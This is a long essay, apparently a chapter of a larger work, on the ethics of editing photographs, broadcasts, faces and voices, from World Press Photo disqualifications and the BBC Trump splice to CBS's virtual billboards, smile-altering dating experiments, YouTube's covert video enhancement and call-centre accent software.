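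In 2010, World Press Photo took back a prize from the Ukrainian photographer Stepan Rudik because he had removed part of a foot, barely visible behind the subject's hand, from a picture of a street fighter. Rudik had also cropped the picture very tightly around the hand, made it black and white, and darkened it heavily at the edges, all of which the contest accepted. Sterile Eye reports that Rudik argued that turning a colour photograph black and white could itself count as a large manipulation. Many people who compare his two versions would probably agree that removing the foot changed the picture least.

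Heavy toning can remove content as thoroughly as cloning does. Brightness in an ordinary digital picture runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Suppose three details in a dim background have values of 20, 30 and 40. If the photographer halves them, they become 10, 15 and 20. The details are harder to see, but they still differ from one another, and doubling the values restores the originals. If the photographer subtracts 40 instead, all three become 0, because nothing can be darker than black. The details disappear, and no later adjustment to that file can recover them.

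World Press Photo's *How is manipulation detected?* describes how analysts compare an entry with its original. They load the two into Photoshop as layers, line them up, and use settings that make any differences visible. They also compare the histograms, which graph the number of pixels at each brightness level, to see whether the entry contains much less information than the original. No fixed amount of loss leads to disqualification. The organisers themselves exclude an entry if the photographer has added or removed an object, but they send heavy toning to the jury to discuss.

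In the 2015 contest, World Press Photo disqualified about 20 per cent of the entries that reached the second-to-last round, up from about 8 per cent the year before. It disqualified so many in the sports stories category that the jury gave no third prize. When the organisers compared entries with the original files, they found that some photographers had removed small details and some had toned so heavily that parts of the picture were lost. The entrants were professionals who knew that somebody might check their work against the published rules. Some of them presumably didn't think they were breaking any rule, which suggests that the rules were less clear than the organisers had hoped. World Press Photo spent the rest of that year consulting photographers on the rules and revised them for 2016, according to its *Why manipulation matters*.

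Lost detail can't be the only test, as Time magazine had shown two decades earlier. For its issue of 27 June 1994, Time asked the artist Matt Mahurin to make a cover from the Los Angeles police photograph of O. J. Simpson, the former football star whom prosecutors had just charged with two murders. Mahurin darkened Simpson's skin, blurred the picture somewhat and shrank the police identification number. Newsweek put the same photograph on its cover that week without those changes, so people could see the two side by side at newsstands. Critics accused Time of making a Black man look more menacing, and public criticism seems to have been the only penalty. Time's managing editor, James Gaines, told readers in the following issue that the magazine had intended no racial implication.

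Darkening Simpson's police photograph for the Time cover changed how a man awaiting trial looked to millions of people, in a way that plays on an old prejudice. It removed fairly little detail, since his features are all still there and lightening the cover would recover most of the original. A better test for this case than the amount of detail lost is the AP's requirement that adjustments restore a picture's authentic nature, or World Press Photo's limit on how far colours may move from the originals, though both take some judgement to apply.

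Time had also partly disclosed the edit by crediting the cover inside the magazine as a photo-illustration, but few people who saw it on a newsstand would have read the credits. The AP's early policy on electronic images, which Nieman Reports' *Photojournalism Dead?* reproduces, required photographers to mention abnormal colour or tone in the caption, where readers would be likely to see it.

### The palace photograph

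In each of these cases the photographer or artist worked for the publisher or had entered its contest. Agencies have less control over pictures that other people give them. On 10 March 2024 Kensington Palace released a photograph of the Princess of Wales with her three children, which it said Prince William had taken. The princess had been out of public view since an operation in January, and many people were speculating about her health. The AP, Reuters, AFP and Getty Images distributed the picture, then told their customers within hours to stop using it. Among other flaws, part of Princess Charlotte's sleeve didn't line up with her hand.

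The next day the princess apologised and said that, like many amateur photographers, she occasionally experimented with editing. The palace did not release the original.

The Conversation points out that a withdrawal of this kind means only that the editing goes beyond what the agencies accept, not that the picture is fake or AI-generated. It isn't unusual for a family to combine the best expressions from several shots. But most people were looking at this picture to find out how the princess was, and without the original, nobody outside the palace, including the agencies, could tell whether more than sleeves had been edited. The agencies therefore withdrew it, though it may well have shown her condition accurately.

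### Real footage, false impression

An editor can also change what a recording shows without retouching any of it. A week before the 2024 US presidential election, the BBC's current affairs programme Panorama broadcast *Trump: A Second Chance?*, which included a 12-second clip of the speech Donald Trump gave to supporters on 6 January 2021, before they attacked the Capitol. The clip joined two remarks Trump made almost 55 minutes apart. In one he told the crowd that they would walk to the Capitol, and in the other he talked about fighting "like hell". In the full speech, he said they would walk there to cheer on members of Congress.

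The edit became a scandal in November 2025, when the Daily Telegraph reported on a leaked memo by a former BBC adviser on editorial standards. The BBC apologised and accepted that the clip gave the mistaken impression of a direct call for violence. Its director-general and head of news both resigned (Associated Press, *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed but tosses 1 claim*, 2026).

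Every frame of the clip was genuine and Trump said every word in it, but the join falsely made two remarks sound like one. Broadcasters cut speeches all the time, and the BBC has argued in court that this was "ordinary editing" to condense seventy minutes into twelve seconds. That defence would be better if viewers had been able to tell that the speech had been cut. A flash of white between the remarks, or a few words from the narrator, would have let them know that time had passed. The NPPA's sixth point applies well here because it covers an image's context as well as its content.

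According to Sanders (2026), in *Trump granted delay in $10 billion BBC lawsuit deposition*, Trump's claim that the BBC used AI to put words in his mouth is false. The BBC needed only ordinary editing software, so a rule that applied only to AI-generated material would have missed one of the best-known misleading edits of recent years.

Trump sued the BBC for $10 billion in a federal court in Florida in December 2025. On 10 November 2026 Judge Jeffrey Kuntz allowed the defamation claim to proceed but dismissed a claim under Florida's unfair trade practices law, because the documentary wasn't commercial speech. He said the splice "was not trimming around the edges" and created something different from the speech, according to Inquisitr's *Judge lets Trump's $10 billion defamation claim against BBC proceed* (2026).

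The BBC then asked an appeals court in Atlanta to step in, which appeals courts rarely do at this stage. The court refused on 1 December (Larson, 2026, *BBC Loses Long-Shot Appeal to Throw Out Trump Defamation Lawsuit*). Trump has until 22 January 2027 to give evidence to the BBC's lawyers, and Kuntz has set the trial for 3 May.

No court has decided whether the BBC defamed Trump. To win, he has to prove that the edit caused him actual damage and that the BBC acted with "actual malice", which in American law means it knew the clip was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The BBC admits the clip was misleading but denies that it was defamatory. Purpose, or at least knowledge, therefore matters a great deal in court, though an editor applying the newsroom rule wouldn't need to consider it.

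### Doesn't every photograph leave things out?

Many photographers think retouching is a strange place to draw the line, because pointing a camera at one thing already leaves out nearly everything else. On 9 April 2003, television viewers around the world watched Iraqis cheer as US marines pulled down a statue of Saddam Hussein in Baghdad. The close shots, which nobody had retouched, suggested a packed square, but wider shots show that much of it was empty. The close shots arguably misled more people, about something more important, than Contreras did by editing a video camera out of a photo.

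One of the replies newsrooms have to this is that they never promised pictures without a viewpoint. World Press Photo wants pictures to represent accurately and fairly the scene the photographer witnessed. A photographer has to stand somewhere, and the picture records what was visible from there. Choosing where to stand is part of being a witness, but a photographer who clones smoke in a picture reports something they didn't see.

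Another reply is that the codes do deal with framing, but outside the paragraph on retouching. According to the text reproduced in CUNY's *Photo Ethics*, the NPPA tells members to provide context and resist staged photo opportunities. Reuters wants captions to mention special lenses and escorted visits.

World Press Photo has also punished a photographer over a caption. In March 2015 it withdrew a first prize from Giovanni Troilo, whose series was about the Belgian city of Charleroi, after learning that he had taken one of the pictures in Brussels. He had misled people about the location, although he hadn't digitally altered the scene.

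Viewers can also make some allowance for framing, because they know that a photograph has edges and that other photographers may have been standing further back, as they were in Baghdad. But when a patch of ground has been cloned, viewers have no reason to look for a second picture.

These are good reasons to have a separate rule for retouching, but they are less convincing as a defence of how newsrooms enforce their rules as a whole. A photographer is much more likely to lose a job over a cloned patch than over a misleading choice of lens, whichever does more harm, because cloning is easy to prove and whether a lens misleads is mostly a matter of opinion. The Panorama case is an exception, probably because it involved speech. Anyone with a full recording of Trump's speech could measure the gap between the two remarks, but it is harder to measure a crowd that a camera left out.

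### Without an editor or an original

Parts of the newsroom rule would work for live edits with very little change. Because the rule is about content, nobody has to work out what the user of a filter intended, or whether software can intend anything. Some of the rule is lists of tools, which a company can apply before a video call starts. The makers of a video-call program could include tools that adjust exposure and reduce noise, and leave out any that generate new detail. European law relies on a related idea when it exempts standard editing from one of its labelling duties.

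Applied strictly, though, the rule would forbid most popular live edits. A beauty filter that hides a scar removes a physical mark, which World Press Photo forbids. The AP has told its photographers not to blur backgrounds digitally, which people on video calls do every day. The headset that keeps the birdsong and drops the other hikers' chatter removes most of the sound.

That doesn't make these edits wrong, because the hiker asked for the edit and knows it is there. A newspaper's readers all get the same picture and have no say in how it is edited. The newsroom distinction is still useful for sorting corrections from alterations, but a ban on all alterations made sense for news because of what newspaper readers had a right to expect.

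The rule against excessive toning is harder to apply to real-time editing software. World Press Photo needs a jury to decide what is excessive, and the jurors can look at the picture and argue about it. Software needs a limit set in advance by someone who doesn't know whose face it will apply to. A level of smoothing that makes no noticeable difference to one person's face could hide a bruise on another's.

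Checking a photo depends most on having the original. World Press Photo asks finalists for the raw file, which holds the data from the camera's sensor before most processing. Photographers who shot only in JPEG, the ordinary compressed format, must send at least seven frames, including three taken before the picture and three after, so that a forger would have to fake the whole sequence.

Reuters takes nearly the opposite view of raw files. Since 2015 it has accepted only pictures that the camera first saved as JPEGs, because raw files give photographers more room to manipulate images, according to The Baron's *Reuters bans raw photo formats* (2015). But a camera's own software has already adjusted the colour, contrast and noise in a JPEG. Even in a newsroom, what counts as "the original" therefore depends partly on which stage of processing people choose to trust. Live editing would require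 the same choice about where the camera's correction ends and editing begins.

People discovered some of the alterations without an original for comparison. The pictures from Walski, Hajj and the palace had visible flaws, which people found because thousands of them could study the same still image for as long as they liked. In other cases an original was available, because Newsweek happened to print the same police photograph as Time and recordings of Trump's speech were easy to find. Someone on a private call usually has no original to check, sees each frame for a fraction of a second, and may be the only person who ever sees it. They are most like the AP's editors, who had no reason to suspect the Contreras picture until he told them about it. Contreras at least knew what he had changed, while a person running accent software may not know that it turned "fifteen" into "fifty".

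A maker can do part of this checking ahead of time. Engineers can run the software on recorded speech and compare the output with the original, much as World Press Photo's analysts do. They might find, say, that it changes one number in ten thousand. That would help an employer decide whether to buy it, but it wouldn't show whether the software changed the amount on a particular customer's bill. Somebody would have to keep the unedited audio to check that, and many callers would mind a permanent recording more than a small risk of error.

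Corrections also need a record. Reuters' *Handbook of Journalism* requires journalists to always correct errors openly. When the agencies withdrew the palace photograph, they could name the picture and tell every customer to stop using it. A company that found a fault in its accent software could write to the call centres that use it, but without a log it couldn't tell them which sentences the agents had misheard.

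## Live alteration in broadcasting

On 31 December 1999, Dan Rather, anchor of the *CBS Evening News*, reported live from Times Square. CBS added a nonexistent CBS News billboard to the live picture behind him, covering a Budweiser advertisement and the giant video screen of a rival network, NBC. Kuczynski (2000) reported the alteration in *On CBS News, Some of What You See Isn't There*, a New York Times article of 12 January.

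CBS had inserted its logo into the previous evening's broadcast from Times Square too, and its morning programme, *The Early Show*, had used the technique almost every day since its debut on 1 November. Logos appeared on the General Motors building, on the back of a horse-drawn carriage in Central Park and in the fountain outside the Plaza Hotel. Some looked painted on a wall or a pavement, according to CBS News' *A Flap Over Digital Imaging* (2000). The programme's executive producer, Steve Friedman, said he wanted to "brand the neighborhood" without ruining it.

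*Genetically Enhanced Arachnids and Digitally Altered Advertisements* (Brown, 2003) reports that about once a week the presenters joked that a logo viewers had just seen was make-believe. The jokes were a limited form of disclosure, but more than Rather's audience got.

### How the insertion worked

The system came from Princeton Video Image (PVI), a New Jersey company that also supplied sports graphics. PVI's *Virtual First Down Line* explains how the system worked in American football, and the Times Square version presumably followed similar steps.

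Before the broadcast, engineers measured each camera's position, calibrated its lens and fitted sensors that reported its direction and zoom 60 times a second. A computer used these readings to work out where a fixed area, such as the front of a building, appeared in the picture. It then resized and repositioned a stored image, such as a logo, to fit that area. If the camera zoomed in until the building looked twice as wide, the logo doubled in width too, so it seemed to be attached to the wall.

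The computer also had to avoid drawing over anything that passed in front of the graphic. In football, it kept an up-to-date record of the colours of the grass and the players, checked the picture pixel by pixel, and left the line out wherever a player or the ball should hide it.

The process took a tenth of a second, or about three frames of American television, so nobody could inspect the result before it aired. But people had already made the important decisions. Eric Shapiro, who directed the *Evening News*, said the news division considered each case before putting a virtual logo on the air. Someone at CBS deliberately covered NBC's screen, whereas the call-centre software changed "fifteen" to "fifty" by mistake.

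Similar technology could also remove things. *Lying with Pixels* (Amato, 2005; first published in 2000) describes a clip of the figure skater Katarina Witt that a political scientist showed at a conference. In the edited version, Witt, her shadow and the ice her skates threw up were gone, leaving an empty rink and the crowd. Amato reported that engineers could already do this during a live broadcast.

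### What each side said

Andrew Heyward, the president of CBS News, called the insertions "part of the evolution of graphics" and said reasonable people could disagree about them, according to Sound & Vision's *Networks in Tiff over Digital Background Alteration*. Leslie Moonves, who ran CBS Television, said he would block NBC's logo again whenever it appeared on his network. *What You See is What You Get*, a student newspaper column by Sachs, reports that Moonves made an exception for logos vital to a news story.

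CBS's defense had some merit. Friedman said the technique didn't distort the content of the news, and indeed nobody came away with a wrong idea of how New York had celebrated. CBS executives distinguished between falsifying a report and changing the background behind an anchor. Even Harry Jessell, editor of the trade magazine Broadcasting & Cable and one of the main critics, told CBS's radio news that blocking out the competition seemed "a fairly legitimate purpose" in a square covered with logos, though he was more worried about where CBS would do it next.

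Shapiro said that Rather hadn't known about the insertion in advance but had known during the broadcast and hadn't objected. But Rather disagreed with his employers and soon called the insertion a mistake. He said he had been wrong not to grasp the ethical implications, and that CBS should at the very least have told viewers.

NBC said it was "shocked and outraged" that CBS News had altered images of public places. NBC had also lost some free publicity on one of the biggest nights of the year, so it wasn't a neutral judge. But Jessell, who had no such stake, also thought viewers should be able to trust that what they saw was really there.

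According to Sachs, CBS also argued that the coverage wasn't really news. That is hard to accept, because CBS News had listed Rather's *Evening News* from Times Square in its own schedule of millennium coverage. In 1994 ABC had reprimanded the reporter Cokie Roberts and the programme's executive producer, and apologised on air, over a misleading background. Roberts had put on a coat and stood in front of a picture of the Capitol inside ABC's Washington bureau, while the anchor told viewers she was reporting from Capitol Hill. Unlike Roberts, Rather was where he seemed to be, but ABC had accepted that a network is responsible for what viewers see behind a reporter.

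Moonves was right that CBS had no duty to advertise NBC. But CBS could have pointed the camera elsewhere or blurred the sign without giving viewers a false belief. Shapiro said the technique worked best "someplace where there is intended to be something", which suggests that CBS wanted viewers to think its inserted billboard was real. If so, this was deception even on the strict definition, although few viewers probably cared whose sign it was.

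### How the dispute ended

In 2000 OTS Signs, which owned the billboard space, sued CBS in a federal court in New York for unfair competition, deceptive trade practices and trespass. It said that CBS had reduced the value of what OTS had sold its clients, and had taken for free what OTS charges for (Broadcasting & Cable's *Virtual ad, real suit*). An advertising lawyer told the magazine that if television covered the square every New Year's Eve, the price of a billboard there would reflect that exposure.

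CBS replied that it had been "perfectly within our rights". PVI's chief executive, Dennis Wilkinson, called the suit ludicrous because "It's CBS' air".

CBS was in the billboard business itself. On 6 December 1999, less than four weeks before the broadcast, the US government filed a complaint about CBS's plan to buy Outdoor Systems, a billboard company. CBS and Outdoor Systems competed directly for outdoor advertising in the New York area, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement*. OTS didn't suggest that this was related to the decision to cover its signs.

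The case never reached trial. CBS settled in 2001 for an undisclosed sum, according to the Corporate Counsel Business Journal. In the Adweek article *Scurvy Little Spider*, a lawyer for the owner of the building with the NBC sign confirmed the settlement.

By then he was suing Sony, whose film *Spider-Man* had replaced a Samsung advertisement in Times Square with one for USA Today. The judge dismissed that claim in *Sherwood 48 Associates v. Sony Corp. of America* (2002), partly because the film mixed the real square with an invented one for artistic purposes. An appeals court later left the trespass claim open for the state courts. The ruling offers little guidance on news broadcasts, because a broadcaster can't defend an altered Times Square in the news as fiction.

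It isn't clear whether CBS ever changed its policy. In January 2000 its standards already banned faking news footage, but a spokeswoman said they didn't yet cover this technology, according to a press report that a reader quoted in Slashdot's *Live or Memorex?*. MediaPost's *New Patent Covers Quality Of Virtual Ads* (2000) mentions that *The Early Show* was still a PVI client that August. By the time of the lawsuit, CBS was also using the technology in its football programme *The NFL Today*. Nothing in the reports of the settlement suggests that CBS promised to stop.

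### What sport was allowed

Sports broadcasters had been using the same technology for some time with much less fuss. The best-known example is the first-down line, a coloured stripe across an American football field that marks how far the attacking team must advance to keep the ball. It appears to lie on the grass under the players' feet, but only television viewers can see it. Broadcasters also inserted advertisements. In baseball, viewers at home saw a sponsor's name on the board behind the batter, while people in the stadium saw only plain green. The San Diego Padres earned nearly $1 million from virtual advertising at one season's home games, according to Brown.

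Some of these insertions had practical benefits. At a rugby match in 2000, rain washed a sponsor's logo off the pitch and onto the players until both teams seemed to be wearing blue, which couldn't have happened with a virtual logo.

Some regulators set limits on these alterations. FIFA, football's world governing body, allowed virtual advertising on parts of the pitch only while the teams were off it, and never on players or spectators. British television rules let broadcasters replace an existing advertisement at the ground but not add to the number or fill an empty billboard. If those rules had applied in New York, the logo in the Plaza's fountain would have broken them, while swapping one sign for another might have been acceptable. The British rules aimed to limit how much advertising viewers saw, not to ensure that the signs were real.

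An official at the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, said the agency would ask whether an advertisement misrepresented "a material aspect of the product". A virtual sign that described a drink accurately could pass that test even though the sign was not physically there.

### Why the billboard was different

Viewers may accept the first-down line because they can tell it is artificial. It moves several times a quarter, faster than anyone could repaint it. The line also represents a real fact about the game that has no physical mark on the field, as the programmer Dan Kaminsky pointed out in a comment on Slashdot. These reasons don't explain why people accepted the baseball advertisements, which were meant to look like ordinary signs.

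CBS's distinction between news and entertainment explains more, since people watching a match are less likely to treat the signs as part of a record, but it doesn't separate CBS's own programmes well. *The Early Show* also came from the news division, yet Brown finds its logos much less troubling than the New Year billboard. Its presenters sometimes acknowledged the alteration, and many of the logos covered only a wall or some water.

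Approval also matters. Wilkinson said that none of PVI's American customers had used its system to block an existing sign at a sporting event. European broadcasters had experimented with changing signs, for example by replacing English-language billboards in a British stadium for viewers in France. The rights-holders had agreed to those changes, whereas nobody asked NBC, Budweiser or OTS.

Even with the rights-holders' approval, however, the French viewers may still believe they are looking at the real billboards. Viewers can object if something they rely on is edited without their knowledge, and the owner of a sign can object if someone covers it without permission. The first-down line gives neither grounds to complain, while the Times Square billboard edit wronged the owners and, in a small way, the viewers. In most virtual advertising, the owners have agreed and the viewers' mistake is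 so minor that few of them mind.

### The Beijing footprints

The opening ceremony of the Beijing Olympics, on 8 August 2008, is a useful test because the owners had no grounds for complaint. Television viewers saw 29 giant firework footprints cross the city towards the stadium, apparently filmed from a helicopter. Nearly all of the sequence was computer animation, although real fireworks did go off along the route. Gao Xiaolong, who led the visual effects team, told the Beijing Times that the 55-second sequence had taken almost a year to make. His team had added haze to match the night air and a slight shake to suggest a helicopter.

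The team finished the animation beforehand and broadcasters showed it within live coverage, so it wasn't strictly a live edit. Newspapers around the world reported it as fakery, even though the organisers had commissioned both the fireworks and the pictures of them, and the ceremony was entertainment. Approval and entertainment were therefore not enough to prevent objections.

Viewers probably felt cheated because of the shake and the haze, which had no purpose except to make people think a camera was there. Nobody would have felt cheated by an obvious cartoon of footprints. On NBC, the presenter Matt Lauer told American viewers that the sequence was "almost animation", which was a fairly good disclosure, if a little vague. Viewers who heard it had much less to complain about than those whose commentators said nothing, although they all saw the same pictures.

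The organisers could also say that the animation showed something that really happened. That makes the footprints less misleading than the CBS billboard, as long as viewers cared about whether the fireworks happened and not about how they looked from the air that night.

### When the editor has something to sell

CBS showed every viewer the same edited picture, but PVI was already planning to aim advertisements at particular homes. In an interview that Princeton Video Image (2000) released that November, Wilkinson said the company could do this by putting its technology in a computer or a set-top box, and that it had arranged to use another firm's software for profiling customers. Signs inserted into the picture had commercial appeal because, unlike advertising breaks, they didn't interrupt a match and viewers couldn't skip them.

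American copyright law bans cable companies from altering the programmes they carry, including by substituting commercials, without consent. This protects the programme's owner. A maker of augmented-reality glasses edits the wearer's view of a street, which has no equivalent owner who could give consent. The OTS case was settled without a ruling on whether the owner of a covered billboard could object.

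The dispute showed that CBS's own anchor and much of its profession wouldn't accept ownership of the channel as an excuse for showing a false sign. A device maker would have even more trouble claiming the display as its own, because the customer has paid for the glasses. But a customer can agree to an edit, which CBS's viewers never did, and the network's critics had no reason to consider what such an agreement would have to include.

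Sachs worried that as media companies merged, almost every advertisement would belong to an ally or a rival of the company showing the picture. The same could be true of advertisements seen through smart glasses. Google and Snap both make smart glasses and earn most of their money from advertising. That gives them a reason to care which signs people see, though it isn't evidence that either company would tamper with one.

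NBC found out what CBS had done because anyone could compare the broadcast with the square. Researchers could still make a similar comparison at the Super Bowl in January 2001, when international viewers saw virtual advertisements for FedEx and Kodak, some of them on the sails of the stadium's pirate ship, and American viewers saw none. According to Sportcal, the researchers timed the FedEx signs at 2 minutes 42 seconds and the Kodak signs at 2 minutes 51 seconds. They had only two versions of the game to watch. If every pair of glasses showed its own version of a street, a company whose sign had disappeared from some of them would have no broadcast to check.

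## Changing how others see and hear you

Like the edit in Times Square, an edit to someone's face or voice can wrong both the source and the perceiver. The source's complaint is more serious here, because people care more about their own face than a company does about its billboard.

### Knowledge and consent

People *know* about an edit when they are aware that it is happening and understand roughly what it changes. They *consent* to it when they also agree to it and could have refused without losing much. People can therefore know about an edit without consenting to it. For example, if an employer announces that accent software will run on every shift, the workers know about it, but their only way to refuse may be to resign.

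Both questions apply separately to the source and the perceiver. With a sender's edit, the source has usually settled them by switching the edit on. Exceptions include apps that add a beauty filter to the phone's own camera, which then filters every video even if the owner has forgotten installing the app.

Asking perceivers for consent every time would be excessive. Nobody asks colleagues for permission to wear mascara or to sound more cheerful than they feel. But perceivers can usually claim a right to know about an edit, so that they can allow for it, ask about it or hang up. The source has a stronger claim when somebody else makes the edit, because telling people afterwards that software changed their face doesn't restore the impression they would have made.

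### A speed-dating experiment

Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, tested what happens when neither side knows. They recruited 31 single heterosexual people, average age 22, for 60 unscripted four-minute speed dates over video. Participants could contact a partner afterwards, so they had a real reason to care how the dates went.

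Software changed both people's smiles on every date. It tracked the mouth and other features, reshaped them, and redrew the skin before the partner saw the picture. It raised both smiles on some dates, lowered both on others, and raised one and lowered the other on the rest. An experimenter set the strength at the start to make the change visible but subtle. Participants saw their partner's edited face but not their own.

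Participants rated each partner from a photograph before the date and answered the same questions again afterwards. When the software had raised a partner's smile, participants thought that partner was keener to see them again, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. They themselves most wanted to meet again when the software had raised both smiles, significantly more than when it had raised one and lowered the other. They also rated conversations more highly when the software had moved both smiles in the same direction, whether up or down.

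Mismatched smiles made a difference, which is odd because nobody could see what the software had done to their own face. A woman could feel the effect of her edited smile only through the way her date behaved towards her. The recordings contain some evidence that this happened, since men raised certain resonances of their voices when the software had raised the woman's smile, though women's voices didn't change in the same way. Someone whose face is edited may therefore be responding to warmth or coolness that the software helped to produce, while believing it is a response to them.

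Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, ending with whether participants thought software had altered their partner's smile. They concluded that nobody had consciously detected the change. To ask the last question, they told participants that some dates had been left unedited. This was false, because they had edited every date. They explained the edits to everyone at the end.

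Participants' ratings of how much their partner had smiled didn't change significantly either, even though they came away with a different idea of how much their partner liked them. Someone misled in this way wouldn't know to complain, because the picture would look fine to them.

The experiment had only 31 people, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. It also left no date unedited and compared raised smiles only with lowered ones, so some of the difference may come from the harm done by lowering smiles. A dating company couldn't use these results to decide whether to add smiles to untouched faces.

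An ethics board had approved the experiment and the participants had signed consent forms, but they couldn't have agreed to this particular edit without spoiling it. If anything made that acceptable, it was that the dates were short, outsiders had reviewed the plan, and the researchers told participants to blame the software for anything uncomfortable. A dating app that did the same thing to increase its number of matches would have none of these excuses. Arias-Sarah and colleagues call covert control over how two other people perceive each other the "most dystopic scenario" for face filters.

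### Can a viewer undo the edit?

*Let the Avatar Brighten Your Smile* (Oh, Bailenson and colleagues, 2016) compared edited smiles with unedited ones. The researchers recruited 158 people and analysed results from 145. Pairs of strangers played a guessing game and got to know each other through cartoonish avatars that copied their expressions. For some pairs, the software made each smile one and a half times as strong.

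Those pairs felt more positive afterwards than pairs whose avatars copied their smiles exactly, scoring 2.95 against 2.57 on a five-point scale. They also had a stronger sense of being with their partner. But they weren't significantly more attracted to each other, and they didn't choose to spend longer with the avatars before meeting in person. More than 90 per cent of participants didn't notice the edit. Unlike the speed daters, they reported seeing more smiling, but they assumed the smiles were their partner's.

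The two experiments used different arithmetic. If *s* is the strength of the real smile, Oh and colleagues' avatars showed

1.5 × *s*,

while the dating software showed roughly

*s* + *c*,

where *c* was a fixed amount, positive or negative. An avatar whose owner wasn't smiling didn't smile either. The dating software could put a trace of a smile on a face that had none.

In both cases a bigger real smile still produced a bigger smile on the screen, so the picture still carried information about the person. A viewer who knew the formula could in principle work out the original smile, but nobody can undo gaze correction this way. Telling viewers that a platform makes smiles 50 per cent stronger would therefore help them more than telling them that it fixes everybody's eyes on the camera. But few people could make that correction by eye during a date, and the stronger smile might still charm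 them.

### What people would accept

In *The shallow of your smile*, Guerouaou, Vaiva and Aucouturier (2021) asked 303 people in France about an imaginary device called MyVoicePlus, which could change the emotion in a person's voice as they spoke. Each participant read 12 short stories about the device, with either the participant or a stranger as the user in all 12. In one story, a waiter used it to earn more tips. In another, a depressed patient used it to sound more enthusiastic with people close to them. Participants rated each use from 1 (totally unacceptable) to 9 (totally acceptable).

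| Use of the device | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Open use, all stories | 6.49 |
| Open use, as a treatment | 6.7 |
| Open use, to improve on normal ability | 6.2 |
| Open use, to reduce anxiety | 6.8 |
| Open use, to reduce anger | 6.5 |
| Open use, to add a smile | 6.3 |
| Hidden from the people the user talks to | 6.08 |
| Hidden from the user | 3.3 |

Participants were nearly as happy with secret use as with open use, as long as the person wearing the device knew about it. They strongly objected to a doctor or life coach hiding its use from the wearer, even when told that this would make the device work much better.

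The figure for hiding the device from other people, 6.08, is an average over three kinds of story, so it only partly reflects judgments about deceiving listeners. In a third of the stories, the device changed how others heard the user. In another third, it changed how the user heard other people, so the people it was hidden from were the ones speaking. In the rest, users heard their own altered voices.

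The wording may also have made participants more accepting. In the English version of the question, users "lie" about the device, but participants answered in French, where the question asked about hiding it (*cacher*), which may have sounded less bad. Guerouaou and colleagues also suggest that participants may have rejected secrecy towards the user partly because they pictured someone fitting a physical device without permission. They might have objected less to an unannounced filter in a meeting program.

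Most of the participants were students, and one of the three researchers advises a company that makes voice-changing software. Neither fact makes the results wrong, but older people who take a lot of sales calls might have been less tolerant.

A survey can find out what people expect, which helps to show whether an edit would mislead them, but even a perfect survey couldn't settle whether secret edits are right. Most people's willingness to accept a waiter's artificial smile doesn't mean a particular customer has accepted it, and the customers who mind most are the ones with grounds to complain.

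Guerouaou and colleagues also tested whether people apply one standard to themselves and another to everyone else. They expected that people might, as they do with self-driving cars, which people want to protect the passengers when they imagine themselves inside. But ratings were almost the same whether participants imagined using the device (6.43) or meeting someone who used it (6.55). This supports tolerance better than the average score does, because it suggests participants weren't just excusing their own use. However, they were told each user's reasons, and a real customer wouldn't know whether a waiter was using the device to treat an illness or to earn a tip.

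### YouTube's sharper faces

In the summer of 2025, some well-known people discovered they were in the position Guerouaou's participants had rejected. Rick Beato, who makes videos about music for more than five million subscribers, thought his hair looked strange in a recent video and that he almost seemed to be wearing make-up, but he wondered whether he was imagining it (Germain, 2025, *YouTube secretly used AI to edit people’s videos*). His friend Rhett Shull found similar flaws in his own videos and showed that the same video looked different on YouTube and Instagram (PetaPixel, 2025, *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent*).

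In August YouTube confirmed that it was experimenting on some Shorts, its short videos, with software that sharpened them and removed blur and noise. Users had been complaining since at least June. The software worked on videos after creators had uploaded them, so this wasn't strictly a live edit, and YouTube had plenty of time to ask the creators first.

The company compared its processing to what a modern phone does while recording. Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, replied that people can choose which features to turn on in their phones. TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* adds that a phone finishes its processing before the owner sees the picture, so the owner can decide not to post it. The public saw a different version of Beato's and Shull's videos from the one they had approved. Koskie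 (2025) points out in *YouTube’s AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated* that viewers didn't know this either.

Newsrooms would count mild noise reduction as a correction, but Germain also describes warped ears and skin that became smoother in places, which goes beyond correction. YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* requires creators to label realistic alterations, such as replacing one person's face with another's. It exempts sharpening, upscaling and beauty filters because minor edits don't mislead viewers about what happened. By that standard, YouTube probably had nothing to disclose to viewers.

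Shull complained that the videos looked AI-generated, which he thought might make viewers trust him less. Viewers could learn everything they wanted to know about guitars from his video and still get a false idea of how he had made it. YouTube's test misses this kind of harm to the creator because it covers only whether viewers are misled about the events on screen.

Beato, on the other hand, told Germain that he had only good things to say about YouTube. Two friends with similar channels reacted very differently, which is a good reason to ask people first. On 26 August, YouTube instead promised an opt-out. According to YouTube's *Video & audio quality enhancements*, it may still enhance videos automatically, but creators can now refuse for their whole channel. They have to find the box under "Advanced settings" on a computer, and the setting applies only to future uploads.

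Leaving the box ticked counts as consent only if the creator knows the box exists, though many creators who don't know wouldn't mind a slightly sharper picture. The arrangement works fairly well for viewers, because they can switch between the higher-resolution version and the one the creator uploaded, which hardly anyone on a video call can do.

### Accents in call centres

When software changes a call-centre agent's accent, the agent usually knows and the caller doesn't. The practice became a political issue in Canada on 30 April 2026, when Roch LeBlanc of the union Unifor told a parliamentary committee that at least one of the three big telecoms companies was masking the accents of agents overseas. Bell and Rogers denied doing so, according to Tech Newsday's *AI accent-masking in call centres sparks scrutiny in Canada* (2026). Telus didn't respond. Its subsidiary Telus Digital sells "AI-powered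 speech enhancement" and promises less background noise, clearer speech and more confident agents, according to Reevely's *Accent-smoothing AI tools conceal customer-service outsourcing, unions allege* (2026).

The software could help callers understand agents. Maura Grossman, quoted in Tech Newsday, points out that it is very hard to get something done on the phone when you can't understand the other person. The software could also protect agents from callers who become rude or suspicious as soon as they hear a foreign accent.

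This second benefit depends on the caller not knowing that software has changed the agent's accent. A caller who dislikes talking to Indians would dislike it just as much if a recorded message disclosed the change. If an edit is material when it affects what people do about something that matters to them, then this edit is material to that caller, who would have behaved differently.

It seems wrong to conclude that the agent owes this caller the truth, because nobody has a right to know an agent's ethnicity in order to be ruder to them. Whether an edit is material should depend both on what the perceiver cares about and on whether they have a legitimate reason to act on the information.

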